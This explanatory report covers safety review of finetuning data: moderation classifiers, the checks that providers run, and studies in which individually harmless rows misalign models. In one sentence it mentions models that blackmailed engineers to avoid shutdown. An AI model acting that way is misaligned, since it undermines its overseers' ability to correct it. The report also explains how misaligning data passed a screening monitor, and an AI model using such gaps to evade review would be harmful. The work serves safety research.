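# Provenance and safety review of finetuning data when every example passes moderation

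## What does it mean for a finetuning example to pass moderation?

Finetuning means training an already trained language model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples. A bank that wants a model to answer customers in the bank's own tone, for instance, can finetune it on examples of such answers. Examples can teach unwanted behavior just as well, so developers usually review the data for safety before training. The common tool is a moderation classifier, a model that scores a text for listed kinds of harmful content, such as hate or self-harm. An example passes moderation when none of its scores is high enough to trigger a flag.

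Moderation judges each example separately, but the model learns from all of them. A dataset in which every example passes can still produce a misaligned model, one whose behavior conflicts with what the developer intended or with users' interests. Such a model might deceive its users or tell them whatever they want to hear. Reviewers can also ask about the data's provenance, which is the record of who or what produced it, what it was made from, and how it changed.

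### The rows and who trains on them

Supervised finetuning (SFT) trains a model on prompts paired with the responses it should learn to give. Each pair is an example, or row. A shop that wants a customer-service model might include a row with the prompt "My parcel is a week late, what can I do?" and the response "I'm sorry about the delay. Send me your order number and I'll ask the carrier today." OpenAI's customer guide, *Supervised fine-tuning*, sets a minimum of just ten rows and reports improvements with 50 to 100. People write some rows, and others contain saved answers from a larger model. OpenAI recommends using such answers to bring a small model close to a large one on a specific task.

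Developers finetune their own models during post-training, the stage after the first training on bulk text and before release. Customers finetune through a provider's service. They upload a file, and the provider runs the training and hosts the result. Microsoft reported before April 2026 that hundreds of customers had run trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words) through finetuned models on its Foundry platform. OpenAI is winding down its self-serve finetuning service. On May 7, 2026, it closed the service to organizations that had never finetuned a model, and from January 6, 2027, even active customers cannot start new jobs.

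Some developers also publish their models' weights, the numbers that training adjusts, so anyone can download them and finetune the model on their own hardware. In *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion*, Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) did this with four small models from the Llama and Qwen families. When people finetune a model this way, nobody screens the data unless the person doing the training decides to.

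### From a text to a verdict

*Reliable Decision from Multiple Subtasks through Threshold Optimization* (2022) defines content moderation in the common way, as a function that takes one piece of content and a policy and returns 1 if the content is harmful under that policy and 0 otherwise.

In practice the function computes a score and applies a cutoff. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI built the classifier behind its Moderation API, a free service that takes in a text and returns scores. OpenAI started with a lightweight GPT model already trained on a large body of text. The team replaced its final layer with eight small networks, one per category, each of which turns the model's internal representation of the text into a single number. This caused less interference between categories than one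 shared network with eight outputs. The team then trained the classifier on labeled texts, many from OpenAI's real traffic. The current version dates from September 2024, builds on GPT-4o and covers thirteen categories.

Each score lies between 0 and 1. OpenAI's *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* (2024) describes the scores as calibrated probabilities of a policy violation. If the calibration holds, about three in ten texts with a score of 0.3 are violations.

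A threshold for each category then turns the score into a decision. In an example from OpenAI's *Moderation* guide, the classifier flags a frame from a war film for violence, with a score of 0.86, but not for graphic violence, with a score of 0.38. The API does not return the thresholds, and a developer in the forum thread *Understanding category_scores moderation values* complained that users have to guess them. Users who want a stricter rule can add their own threshold. Mozilla.ai's page *OpenAI moderation* documents software that checks each text in a list separately and rejects it if OpenAI flags it or if its highest category score exceeds the user's threshold.

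OpenAI advises developers to treat moderation scores as signals for their own policy, not as an automatic block. It also cautions that a refusal can trigger a flag because it may discuss the harmful thing it declines to help with. Finetuning examples that teach a model to refuse dangerous requests may therefore fail a check that examples of bad career advice pass.

### How accurate the scores are

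OpenAI publishes accuracy figures as the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC). Suppose a classifier checks 1,000 texts, 100 of which are harmful. At one threshold it flags 90 texts, 60 of which are harmful. Its precision, the share of flagged texts that are harmful, is 60/90, or 0.67. Its recall, the share of harmful texts that it flags, is 60/100, or 0.6. At a lower threshold it flags 200 texts, 80 of which are harmful, so recall rises to 0.8 and precision falls to 0.4. Plotting precision against recall for every possible threshold gives the curve, and a perfect classifier has an area of 1 under it.

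A guessing classifier's score on this measure equals the share of harmful cases in the test, which is 0.1 in the example above (Saito and Rehmsmeier, 2015, *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*). On some other measures, guessing would score 0.5.

The figures in OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) are for text only:

| Category | What it covers | AUPRC |
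|---|---|---|
| Sexual | Content meant to arouse, or that promotes sexual services | 0.950 |
| Violence | Death, violence or physical injury | 0.875 |
| Sexual/minors | Sexual content involving anyone under 18 | 0.872 |
| Self-harm | Promotion or depiction of self-harm | 0.841 |
| Harassment | Harassing language toward any target | 0.832 |
| Self-harm/intent | A speaker's own self-harm, present or planned | 0.826 |
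| Violence/graphic | Violence in graphic detail | 0.822 |
| Hate | Hate based on race, religion, gender and similar traits | 0.790 |
| Illicit | Advice on how to commit illicit acts | 0.747 |
| Illicit/violent | The same, with violence or getting a weapon | 0.725 |
| Hate/threatening | Hate with violence or serious harm | 0.711 |
| Self-harm/instructions | Encouragement of self-harm, or instructions for it | 0.673 |
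| Harassment/threatening | Harassment with violence or serious harm | 0.637 |

Random guessing scores lower on rarer categories, and OpenAI does not state how common each category is alongside the figures, so the table does not quite show that the classifier is worst at threats. The document dates from June 2026, but the tests date from the model's release in September 2024 and use public data.

The figures also don't carry over directly to a real dataset, where harmful texts may be much rarer. In a sample of user prompts taken by Markov and colleagues, 0.04% involved self-harm and 0.017% involved hateful threats. Saito and Rehmsmeier show the effect of rarity with a toy classifier that catches 60% of positive cases and wrongly flags 40% of negative ones. Its precision is 0.6 when half of the cases are positive and 0.33 when a quarter are.

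*BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026), an independent test, ran 24 moderation systems on 1,100 plainly harmful prompts and 300 harmless ones, and 23 systems on a matching set of model responses. OpenAI's classifier caught 74.1% of the harmful prompts, with a false positive rate (the share of harmless texts wrongly flagged) of 2.3%. For responses, the figures were 69.9% and 0.7%. The best systems caught about 95% of both harmful prompts and harmful responses. In a finetuning file of 10,000 rows, ten of them harmful, OpenAI's classifier would catch about seven harmful rows, miss three, and flag about 70 harmless ones at its rates for responses.

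Part of the shortfall comes from the choice of categories. The benchmark includes kinds of harm that OpenAI's list lacks, and the classifier did badly on them. It caught 38% of harmful prompts about manipulation, including scams and misinformation, and 47% of those about academic dishonesty, spam and the like, compared with 95% for physical harm. Sexual content is an exception to this pattern, because it is on OpenAI's list but the classifier caught only 68% of those prompts.

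Whether an example passes moderation also depends on the cutoff. Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B, the best performer on prompts, has a middle label for controversial texts. It caught 94.9% of harmful prompts when Waibl and colleagues counted that label as harmful and 82.3% when they did not. "Passed moderation" therefore means little unless we know which classifier someone used and where they set the cutoff.

### Checking rows and training on their sum

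A perfect classifier would leave a further problem, which is easiest to see in symbols. Write the dataset as rows z₁, z₂, …, zₙ, each a prompt with its response. Let s(z, c) be the score of row z in category c, and t(c) the threshold for that category. A per-example check, meaning any test that accepts or rejects each row without regard to the others, accepts the whole dataset when

s(zᵢ, c) < t(c) for every row i and every category c.

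Training computes something else. For each row, the training program calculates a loss: the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the row's response, given its prompt. The lower that probability, the higher the loss. The program then finds g(z, θ), the direction in which a small change to the weights θ would raise the loss fastest, and moves the weights a short step the opposite way. With starting weights θ₀ and step size η, one pass through the data ends at

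θₙ = θ₀ − η · [g(z₁, θ₀) + g(z₂, θ₁) + … + g(zₙ, θₙ₋₁)].

Real training programs process rows in batches, go through the data several times and rescale the steps. The final weights are still the starting weights plus a sum to which every row contributes.

The acceptance condition tests each row separately and does not depend on the initial weights θ₀. Two datasets that pass separately therefore also pass when combined. A row that passes once also passes when repeated a thousand times, although a thousand copies can move the weights much further than one. The verdict is the same for every model a customer might train on the file, but the training result varies because each update depends on the model's current weights. Updates that point in the same direction add up, and a check on single rows cannot detect this.

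The check is still worth running. Instructions for making a weapon are harmful whatever rows surround them, and scoring rows one by one is an easy way to find them that needs no access to the model and no training run. However, the absence of harmful rows doesn't mean the trained model will be safe.

### What the categories leave out

The most obvious omission is wrong advice, since none of OpenAI's thirteen categories covers an answer that is polite, legal and false. This omission is typical of moderation tools. Waibl and colleagues did not verify the facts in their harmful test responses because a moderation system's job is "not to audit factual accuracy." But false answers can do a lot of damage as training data. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) describes models finetuned on wrong advice about cars, careers or education. The starting model, OLMo 3 7B, gave aligned answers to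 more than 95% of a set of test questions, as judged by another model. After finetuning, more than 40% of answers were misaligned, including some on subjects far from the training advice.

Flattery has no category either, and it is harder to identify from a single row. "This is a strong business plan" may be an honest opinion, but it becomes part of a problematic pattern when the responses in a dataset praise every plan. Deliberate underperformance, where a model does worse than it can, is also hard to identify from a single row, because one weak answer to a hard question looks like an ordinary mistake.

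A longer list of categories would help with some of this. A reviewer with a fact-checking tool could catch much of the wrong advice, since each of those rows contains an identifiable error. But fact-checking fails when the rows contain no error. Bakman and colleagues trained on responses that were appropriate in their own setting, got misaligned answers in another, and concluded that checking individual samples is not enough. Stricter monitoring of rows also has limits. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) includes ten datasets of 1,000 examples, each built around a specific failure, and a safety monitor did not flag their rows.

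Moderation scores contain no information about provenance because the classifier's only input is the content of the row. A sentence gets the same score whether a nurse wrote it, a customer copied it from a website or another model generated it. Information about its origin has to come from a record kept alongside the data.

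## What do finetuning providers and AI developers check today?

Companies that finetune models for customers check more than individual training examples. *Detecting adversarial fine-tuning* (2025) lists the usual defenses: filtering the dataset, evaluating the finetuned model, and moderating its inputs and outputs during use. OpenAI and Microsoft automatically check the data before training and the model afterward for every job. Thinking Machines Lab, whose Tinker service also finetunes models for customers, reserves the right to inspect the data but accepts no obligation to do so.

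### One job at OpenAI

A customer uploads a file of training examples, picks a base model and starts a job. In the forum thread *Fine-tuning job fails after 3 retries during moderation eval refusals_v3*, a customer posted the log of a job on GPT-4.1 mini. OpenAI's system validated the files in seven seconds, and training began three seconds later. After about 47 minutes, the model was finished and the system began evaluating it against OpenAI's usage policies.

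The log does not show what validation involves, and the check may cover only the file's format. Error messages show that OpenAI also screens the content. One, quoted by a developer in the thread *Public Moderation API Passed, But Fine-Tuning File Still Rejected*, gives two possible reasons for blocking the file: the file "contains too many examples that violate OpenAI's usage policies," or it is an attempt to create model outputs that would violate them.

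"Too many" suggests that OpenAI counts violations and tolerates a few. Let v(zᵢ) be 1 if row zᵢ violates the policies and 0 if it does not. The rule would then block a file when

v(z₁) + v(z₂) + … + v(zₙ) > m

for some allowance m. A provider has good reason to set m above zero. Waibl and colleagues found that OpenAI's public classifier wrongly flags 0.7% of harmless responses. If those errors are independent, a file of 100 harmless rows has about a 50% chance of containing at least one false flag (1 − 0.993¹⁰⁰), and for 1,000 rows the chance is above 99.9%. With no allowance, almost every large file would fail.

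Such a count adds up verdicts on single rows across the whole file, so it is zero when no row violates a policy, whatever a model would learn from the rows together. The other reason in the message, about the outputs a file is meant to produce, might refer to a judgment of the file as a whole. OpenAI does not explain in the message how it would make that judgment.

After training, OpenAI tests the finished model in 13 safety categories, each with a pass threshold set in advance. If too many of the evaluated examples in any one category fail, OpenAI blocks the model from deployment, even if it passes the other twelve. OpenAI then tells the customer which categories the model failed, so that the customer can add training data on those subjects and try again.

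Nine of these 13 categories also appear among the 13 in OpenAI's Moderation API. The evaluation has no separate categories for general harassment, general self-harm, graphic violence or violent illicit acts. It adds propaganda, two grades of sensitive data, and "advice." OpenAI defines "advice" as advice that violates its policies, so the category may not cover wrong advice that moderation misses, such as false advice about car maintenance. The evaluation also has no category for deception or flattery.

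The evaluation seems to measure mainly whether the model still refuses harmful requests. It appears in the log as "refusals_v3," and a user who replied to the log's author gave the same explanation. An error message in another thread, *Fine-tuning Safety Evaluation Error*, lists hate as one of the categories tested.

A refusal test examines the trained model, so it can catch a problem that checks on single rows cannot. If individually harmless rows together weaken the model's refusals, the file could pass a row-by-row screen and the model could still fail the refusal test. The test is less suited to catching a model that refuses dangerous requests but gives harmful answers to ordinary ones.

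### The same job at Microsoft

Microsoft hosts OpenAI's models on its Azure cloud and applies its own checks to finetuning. Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)* describes two. In one of the two, Microsoft evaluates the data before training for violence, sexual content, self-harm, and a category it calls "hate and fairness." If it finds harmful content above a set severity, the job fails and the customer gets a message listing the categories detected.

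After training, Microsoft's system simulates a conversation with the new model and looks for harmful answers in the same four categories. If the rate of such answers is too high, the customer cannot deploy the model. Microsoft does not charge for a training run that fails either check.

The evaluations run in a private workspace for each customer, and afterward Microsoft keeps only the verdict, deployable or not deployable. This protects confidential data, but if a model later misbehaves, the evaluation record will contain little more than the fact that the model passed.

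Those details come from a page about GPT-4 and GPT-4o. In a newer transparency note, which also discusses GPT-5.4, Microsoft still describes checks on both the training data and the outputs of finetuned models. Customers cannot change the thresholds, and any special filter settings they have for deployed models do not apply to these checks.

Once a customer deploys a model, finetuned or not, Microsoft also evaluates prompts and answers in real time and filters harmful content. This third check can stop a violent answer from a model that passed the first two, but it is no better than they are at catching a false answer that is politely worded.

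Microsoft expects customers to select their training data carefully, test the model on varied inputs and audit its behavior, and it does not fact-check the content they provide. In the transparency note, Microsoft warns that narrow training data can make a model worse on other subjects, that a badly finetuned model may repeat private information from its training data, and that customers may be unable to explain why a model produces unexpected outputs.

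Microsoft offers a tool for some of this testing. According to Microsoft, one GPT-4o model sends adversarial prompts to the customer's application, and another labels the resulting content by risk, from very low to high. If the customer runs the tool, these risk labels can give them more evidence than a pass or fail result.

Neither company describes checking the provenance of finetuning data. Microsoft's conditions of use do allow customers to use data generated by its hosted models only to finetune other models on Microsoft's services, but this restriction is not part of the data check that Microsoft describes.

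### What rejected customers report

Strict filters have drawbacks, and the public evidence of them is mostly anecdotal complaints on support forums. Outsiders cannot inspect the files to tell whether a rejection was a mistake, and customers whose jobs succeed have little reason to post. The complaints therefore show what can go wrong, but they cannot be used to estimate how often it does.

Developers commonly complain that a file passes OpenAI's public moderation tool and then fails OpenAI's screen for finetuning files. The developer in *Public Moderation API Passed, But Fine-Tuning File Still Rejected* checked every row and found almost none flagged. In *Fine-tuning blocked*, another developer reports finding no flagged rows even with a cutoff of 0.001, which is far stricter than normal. That developer says OpenAI accepted the same dataset for GPT-3.5 but rejected it for models in the GPT-4o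 and GPT-4.1 families.

If these accounts are right, the screen for finetuning files differs from the free public tool, and a file can pass or fail depending on which model the customer wants to train. That could be sensible, since the same rows can affect two models differently, or OpenAI may have applied an older or looser check to GPT-3.5. Either way, customers cannot rely on the public tool to predict whether a file will pass.

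Data that passes one company's moderation tool can also fail another company's check. Cohen (2024), in *OpenAI Finetuning failed RAI checks, but moderation API didn't*, describes a finetuning job that Azure rejected for violent content. Some of the data came from films and television shows. Cohen removed every conversation in which OpenAI's moderation tool flagged a message, resubmitted the rest and got the same error. Azure did not identify the offending rows, so Cohen could not tell how much of the dataset was at fault.

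The check can be right about the content and still block a legitimate project. *RAI checks when training a fine-tuned model in Azure AI* (Ayala, 2025) describes a classifier project that needed the violent examples Azure rejected. Ayala's organization already had permission to loosen the content filters on deployed models, but this did not affect the training check. A model needs to see violent text to learn to recognize it, and a filter that scores only the text cannot take that purpose into account.

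Some rejections reflect problems with file handling rather than safety standards. Hassan K (2025) reported that Azure rejected about a third of a set of engineering images. The error message listed 889 files as not being images, although the customer said they opened normally. It also listed 131 images as containing captchas (the puzzles websites use to tell people from bots) and seven as containing faces or people.

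Bugs also affect the test of the finished model. The job in the log above failed after three attempts because of an internal error, with no finding against the model. In *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, a customer retrained with the same settings on a dataset that had passed before, and the new model failed. A reply said that OpenAI had rolled out an update and that new jobs should work. Someone in *Fine-tuning Safety Evaluation Error* asked for release notes about the fix and was told there was no further information to share.

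These episodes matter for safety as well as convenience. A careful customer who does not know which rows caused a rejection may delete harmless ones, including examples that teach the model to refuse. One user in the thread with the job log pointed out that the final test requires refusals, but adding refusals to the file may get it rejected at the start. Providers have a reason to keep their explanations short, because detailed feedback would also help someone slip harmful data through. One compromise would be to name the rows only to customers with an established record.

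### A right to inspect

Thinking Machines Lab's *Service Terms of Use*, last revised on January 10, 2026, give the company the right "but not the obligation" to monitor customers' use of its services and their content, including their datasets, by automated or manual review. The terms also allow it to remove content and suspend accounts.

The terms make customers responsible for their datasets, including whether the data is suitable for the purpose. The company accepts no responsibility for the resulting finetuned models. It may let customers download the weights of certain open models, along with the customers' modifications to them. Suspending a customer's account does not stop a downloaded model, because it runs on the customer's hardware.

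Thinking Machines Lab's *Model Acceptable Use Policy*, dated July 15, 2026, covers the use of model weights that the company makes available. It bans fraud, harassment and weapons development, among other uses. Users are responsible for what they build and for anyone they give access to, and they must tell end users about known material limitations and risks. The policy does not describe any check on training data.

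Rules like these give the company grounds to act against deliberate misuse but do little about accidental misalignment, because a customer who does not know that a dataset has damaged a model cannot disclose the damage. The company may well run automatic checks under its right to monitor, but the terms do not guarantee them.

| Where the finetuning happens | Check on the data | Check on the finished model |
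|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Automatic screen against usage policies | Automatic test in 13 categories, which can block deployment |
| Microsoft Azure | Automatic screen in four categories | Automatic test in the same four categories, which can block deployment |
| Tinker | Right to inspect, with no obligation | No test promised in the terms |
| The user's own hardware | Only what the user runs | Only what the user runs |

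### Who reviews after OpenAI's service closes

OpenAI is ending its part of this arrangement in stages, according to its *Deprecations* page. It closed finetuning to newcomers on May 7, 2026. On July 2, 2026, it stopped accepting jobs from organizations that had not used a finetuned model in the previous 60 days. It will stop accepting all new jobs on January 6, 2027.

Existing finetuned models will keep running until OpenAI retires their base models. That date has passed for some of them. OpenAI set October 23, 2026 as the shutdown date for finetuned versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1 nano.

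Customers who remain will also have to organize more of their own testing. OpenAI advises them to run their own evaluations of finetuned models, because its safety test may not cover their particular use. But OpenAI is also retiring Evals, its platform for running such evaluations, with the shutdown scheduled for November 30, 2026. It directs users to instructions for moving to another tool, Promptfoo.

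*Fine-tune gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini only on Microsoft Foundry* (davevoutila, 2026) announced in February 2026 that Microsoft would keep finetuning open to current customers of those two models and would be the only provider to offer it from April. A customer who moved a GPT-4o project from OpenAI to Azure therefore went from a final test covering 13 categories to one covering four. The shorter list is not necessarily weaker, since a broad category can cover several narrow ones, but passing one company's test does not guarantee that a model would pass the other's.

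Other customers may turn to open-weight models on their own machines, where they gain privacy and control but become the only reviewers.

Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) warn in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* that finetuning can remove a model's safety features even when the data contains no harmful content. They think most well-intentioned developers are probably unaware of this. Azure tests the finished model automatically, but a developer who finetunes on private hardware must first know about the risk, then find a suitable test and decide what counts as a pass.

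The closure will also make safety testing less consistent. OpenAI could apply the same thresholds to every customer's model and change them for everyone at once. Developers working separately will choose different tests, and some will choose none, so their models will lose the minimum check that was automatic before. This won't necessarily make every model less safe. A hospital that tests its model thoroughly on medical questions, for example, may learn more than it would have from a provider's general test.

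### How developers screen their own data

AI developers also finetune their own models before release, and no outside service checks the finetuning data for them. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) report that Anthropic uses existing Claude models to generate training data and to assess the alignment of newly trained models. If an existing model has a flaw that it does not recognize as one, it could introduce the flaw into the data and then miss it when assessing the new model.

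Automated review can work on a large scale. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 481 million transcripts for cases in which Claude had gained unauthorized access to outside systems during security tests. Some of the transcripts came from reinforcement learning environments, which are tasks where a model practices and receives rewards for good results.

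The scan first looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and picked out 9.2 million transcripts, about 2% of the total. Claude then reviewed those and found the four incidents Anthropic already knew about and no others of similar or greater severity.

This method makes a huge collection manageable, but a transcript that the first filter doesn't flag never reaches the more capable reviewer. Anthropic had already seen a search miss an incident when an earlier scan of roughly 141,000 transcripts left out a set that included the fourth one. The larger scan also looked for internet access, so its clean result doesn't show whether any training data teaches bad behavior.

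Anthropic uses monitors to screen its training data for concerning content. In a stress test reported in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) found data that passed a monitor similar to Anthropic's production monitor but still misaligned a small research model. They describe such screening as one of Anthropic's several defenses.

Anthropic also tests its models during training. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude 4 was the first model family to undergo a live alignment assessment at this stage. The assessment found, among other problems, that the models tended to take seriously harmful actions in fictional ethical dilemmas. In related research, models from several companies even blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down.

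## How can acceptable examples add up to unacceptable behavior?

Each finetuning example changes the model slightly, and these changes add up when they point the same way. This is how a bank's examples teach a model a polite tone, and they can also teach it anything else they have in common.

### Why small effects add up

Suppose a dataset has 1,000 rows, and each row moves some unwanted behavior, such as a tendency to recommend keeping people's data, by 0.01 on a scale that measures it. Each row also moves the behavior up or down by a random amount, with a standard deviation (a measure of its typical size) of 0.05.

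In any one row, the shared push is only a fifth as large as the noise, and about 42% of the rows would move the behavior the other way. Suppose a reviewer could measure each row's effect exactly and compared one row from this dataset with one from a dataset with no shared push. The row from this dataset would have the higher value only 56% of the time, so the reviewer would do little better at telling them apart than the 50% expected from guessing.

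Over n rows, the shared part grows in proportion to n, but the noise grows only with its square root because random movements partly cancel:

shared part = 0.01 × n

standard deviation of the noise = 0.05 × √n

The shared part and the noise are equal after 25 rows. After 1,000 rows, the shared part is 10 and the noise is about 1.6, so the effect is obvious.

I chose these numbers for illustration, and the calculation assumes that every row has the same shared push, that the random parts are independent, and that the effects add. In real training, each update depends on the weights left by earlier rows, and rows from one template may share their "random" part too. The behavior may also not change in proportion to the weights.

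In *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model on harmful answers and used the change in its weights to define a "danger" direction. They then finetuned Qwen3-8B on 5,000 harmless rows and tracked its movement along that direction. The movement grew steadily, as a simple sum of the examples' effects would predict, but safety fell unevenly. The model's safety score fell only from about 5 to 4 while the weights covered most of the distance, then dropped below 1 even though the weights were moving more slowly. A good safety score halfway through training is therefore weak evidence that the finished model will be safe.

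### Behavior that is right in one setting and wrong in another

Sometimes the training examples share a behavior that is right for their subject, and the model carries it into a setting where it is wrong. Bakman and colleagues call this context confusion.

One of their training rows is about whether a wildlife survey should filter out background sounds before storing its recordings. The response sensibly recommends keeping the raw sound, since better software might later pick out faint calls. The matching test question is whether a smart-home service should get consent before keeping background sounds from people's homes. The original Llama-3-8B recommended explicit consent. After finetuning on 1,000 rows about research data and similar subjects, it recommended preserving the raw recordings and noted that background noise can reveal when someone is home.

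The experiment had three such pairs of subjects. For gender equality, the training rows came from fields such as animal breeding, where selection by sex is normal, and the test questions were about people. For privacy, the rows recommended keeping or sharing data where that was appropriate, and the questions involved personal data. For physical safety, the rows factually described dangerous acts, such as punches in a boxing match, and the questions asked how to keep people safe.

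GPT-5.6 Sol wrote 1,000 training rows and 1,000 test questions for each pair. Bakman and colleagues removed any training row that a judge model flagged as misaligned, generally less than 1% of the rows. The judge also scored the finetuned models' answers for misalignment from 0 to 100, and a coherent answer that scored 70 or above counted as misaligned.

| Model | Gender equality, before and after | Privacy, before and after | Physical safety, before and after |
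|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.6% → 34.4% | 1.0% → 11.9% | 6.9% → 18.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 1.6% → 29.2% | 0.2% → 15.3% | 6.3% → 17.0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 3.0% → 43.6% | 2.4% → 31.2% | 25.8% → 31.4% |
| Llama-3-8B | 3.4% → 51.1% | 2.2% → 28.2% | 20.9% → 27.2% |

Misaligned answers on gender equality rose from 0.6–3.4% to 29.2–51.1%, and on privacy from 0.2–2.4% to 11.9–31.2%. Misaligned answers on physical safety rose less for the Llama models, which already did badly on those questions.

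The damage was mostly limited to the matching subject. Emergent misalignment is broad misbehavior after finetuning on data with a narrow flaw. On a standard set of questions for detecting it, no finetuned model gave more than 2% misaligned answers, so a developer who ran only that test would have seen almost nothing wrong.

The test questions deliberately resembled the training questions, which might explain the misalignment, so Bakman and colleagues had a model reword them. On privacy, this lowered the misalignment rates, but they stayed well above those of the original models, so shared wording explains only part of the effect.

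They also looked for context confusion in Dolly, an existing public dataset of instructions and answers. They selected 391 rows in which the response prefers some options over others, such as which foods to eat on a keto diet, and wrote matching questions about groups of people. In response to a question about how to make a fair hiring decision without age stereotypes, the finetuned Qwen3-8B recommended prioritizing younger applicants.

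As a control, they finetuned the same models on 391 random Dolly rows, which raised misalignment on these questions less. In a second control, they paired random sets of rows with questions matched to them, and the increase was again much smaller. This is good evidence that ordinary data can cause context confusion. The experiments don't measure how often real users would ask the questions that expose it, since the test questions were written to match the rows.

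General safety data did not reliably help. Bakman and colleagues added as many as 4,000 safe answers to the 1,000 privacy rows, and the misalignment rate remained high. But 50 examples of good answers about personal data brought it back to the level of the original models. For gender equality, 25 targeted examples were enough. To choose such examples, someone first has to guess where the behavior will cause trouble, which is difficult.

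### What happens inside the model

A language model converts each question into lists of numbers, called internal representations, as it computes an answer. Before finetuning, the training questions and their matching test questions had very similar representations. Finetuning shifted both in similar directions.

In simplified form, a layer multiplies a representation h by weights W. If training changes the weights by ΔW, the layer's output for h changes by hΔW. Two questions with similar values of h therefore get similar changes in output, even if one is about wildlife and the other is about someone's home.

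Bakman and colleagues tested this explanation in two ways. First, they added the average shift in the training questions to the test questions inside the original model, without any finetuning. This produced more misaligned answers than adding a random shift did. Second, they made the model's internal representations of the training questions less similar to those of the test questions during finetuning. Misalignment fell in most settings, but the models learned their training rows somewhat less well.

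These results suggest that context confusion is hard to spot by reading the data, because the risk depends partly on which subjects the model represents as similar, and a reviewer can't see that in the text of a row.

A related failure affects larger commercial models. In *Privacy Collapse*, Goel, Emde and colleagues (2026) created 3,000 requests to an office assistant, each with two equally useful responses. The assistant used relevant emails and files without asking in one response and asked for permission first in the other. Both responses were acceptable in an office where the assistant had access to the files.

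The team finetuned several models, including GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, on each version and tested whether they could still identify when sharing information was appropriate. Models trained on the first version lost 70.2% of their original accuracy on average. Models trained on the second lost less than 1.5%, so finetuning alone did not cause the drop.

Ordinary datasets had smaller effects. Training on conversations about emotional situations cut accuracy by 20–24%, and training on customer-support conversations cut it by 17–19%, but training on math problems made almost no difference. For the models finetuned on the two conversational datasets, scores on a test of harmful tasks changed by at most 2%, so that test would not have revealed the problem. Goel and colleagues attribute the problem to a conflict between helpfulness and privacy. Bakman and colleagues suspect a special case of context confusion,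 but neither group's study compares the two explanations directly.

### Accidental links between wording and behavior

Developers often assemble training data from separate blocks, each meant to teach one thing, such as coding or correcting false claims. *Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi et al., 2026) shows that a model can also learn to treat accidental features of a block, such as the wording of its questions, as signals for when to use a behavior.

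A clear example comes from Tülu 3, an open model whose developer, Ai2, published its training data. About 250 rows of that data ask when someone invented something they did not invent, such as when James Watt invented the airplane. The responses correctly reject the claim. But after training, the model also denied that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod. It had learned to reject questions in this form, whether or not the claim was true.

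A fact-checker would approve all 250 rows, but the dataset has too few questions in the same form with true claims. Murray and colleagues confirmed that this was the problem by training models on different mixtures. Removing the rejections reduced the error, and so did adding true claims with correct answers. In every case, the models kept the intended skill and still rejected more than 90% of false claims.

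Finding such links takes two steps. The team's first tool, SURF, searches for prompts that trigger a chosen failure, such as writing unrequested code. It combines features like "formal wording" or "a question about science" into new prompts, has a judge model score the answers, and reuses the features that led to the worst answers.

The second tool, TURF, looks for the source of a bad answer in the training data. A language model first describes each training prompt and each response in ten short phrases. TURF then takes the phrase that best describes the bad answer, finds the 1,000 closest matches among the training responses, and counts the features their prompts share.

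The common feature behind Tülu 3's unwanted code was formal, elaborate wording, which appeared in 831 of the 1,000 matches. The word "elucidate" appears about 2,000 times in the training data, and 85% of those uses are in a single coding dataset. Each coding example may be good on its own, but together they associate an unusual word with code.

A match like this shows only a correlation, so experiments that change the data are more convincing. In another experiment, the team studied Tülu 3's habit of ending answers to two-part math problems with "I hope it is correct." The phrase appears in over 100,000 training examples. When the team removed it from the data, models trained on the edited data never used it.

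Murray and colleagues found similar failures in commercial models from late 2025. When asked whether 5 + 8 = 13, Claude Haiku 4.5 said no and then gave 13 as the correct answer. Claude Opus 4.5 treated a message about a child accidentally locked in a room as a riddle. The training data for these models is private, so the team could not confirm the cause. SURF deliberately searches for failures, so its success rates do not show how often users encounter them.

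### Ordinary data that weakens refusals

Earlier work also found the loss of safety features that Fraser and colleagues warn about. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) reported that GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2-7b-Chat became more willing to help with harmful requests after finetuning on harmless data. They used Dolly and Alpaca, a similar public dataset with answers from an OpenAI model, and tested the finetuned models on 330 harmful instructions.

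After one pass of finetuning on Alpaca, the share of answers with the worst harmfulness score rose from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama 2. Finetuning on Dolly had a somewhat smaller effect. Mixing 500 examples of safe behavior into the data lowered the GPT-3.5 Turbo figure to 19.7%, but using 1,000 lowered it no further.

Fraser and colleagues later tested how consistent the effect is by finetuning two small models on the same two datasets, five times each with different random seeds, the numbers that fix the random choices in a training run. Finetuning made the models substantially more harmful in every case, but the amount varied. In the most extreme case, a 1-billion-parameter Llama model fulfilled 73% of unsafe requests with one seed and 82% with another.

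Finetuning the Llama model on its own answers to the training questions did far less damage, which suggests that the unfamiliar content or style of the original answers causes most of the problem.

The effect of finetuning on safety also depends on the model's earlier safety training. Hsiung, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning*, trained versions of Llama 2 on different sets of 5,000 safety examples and then finetuned them on Alpaca. The harmfulness score was 44.67% when the safety examples closely resembled Alpaca and 39.67% when they did not. The gap grew to about 10 points when extra safety examples were mixed into the finetuning data. The pattern was less clear with only 1,000 initial safety examples, where a randomly selected set did worse than both the similar and dissimilar sets. Still, the result suggests one reason the same file can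 do more damage to one model than to another.

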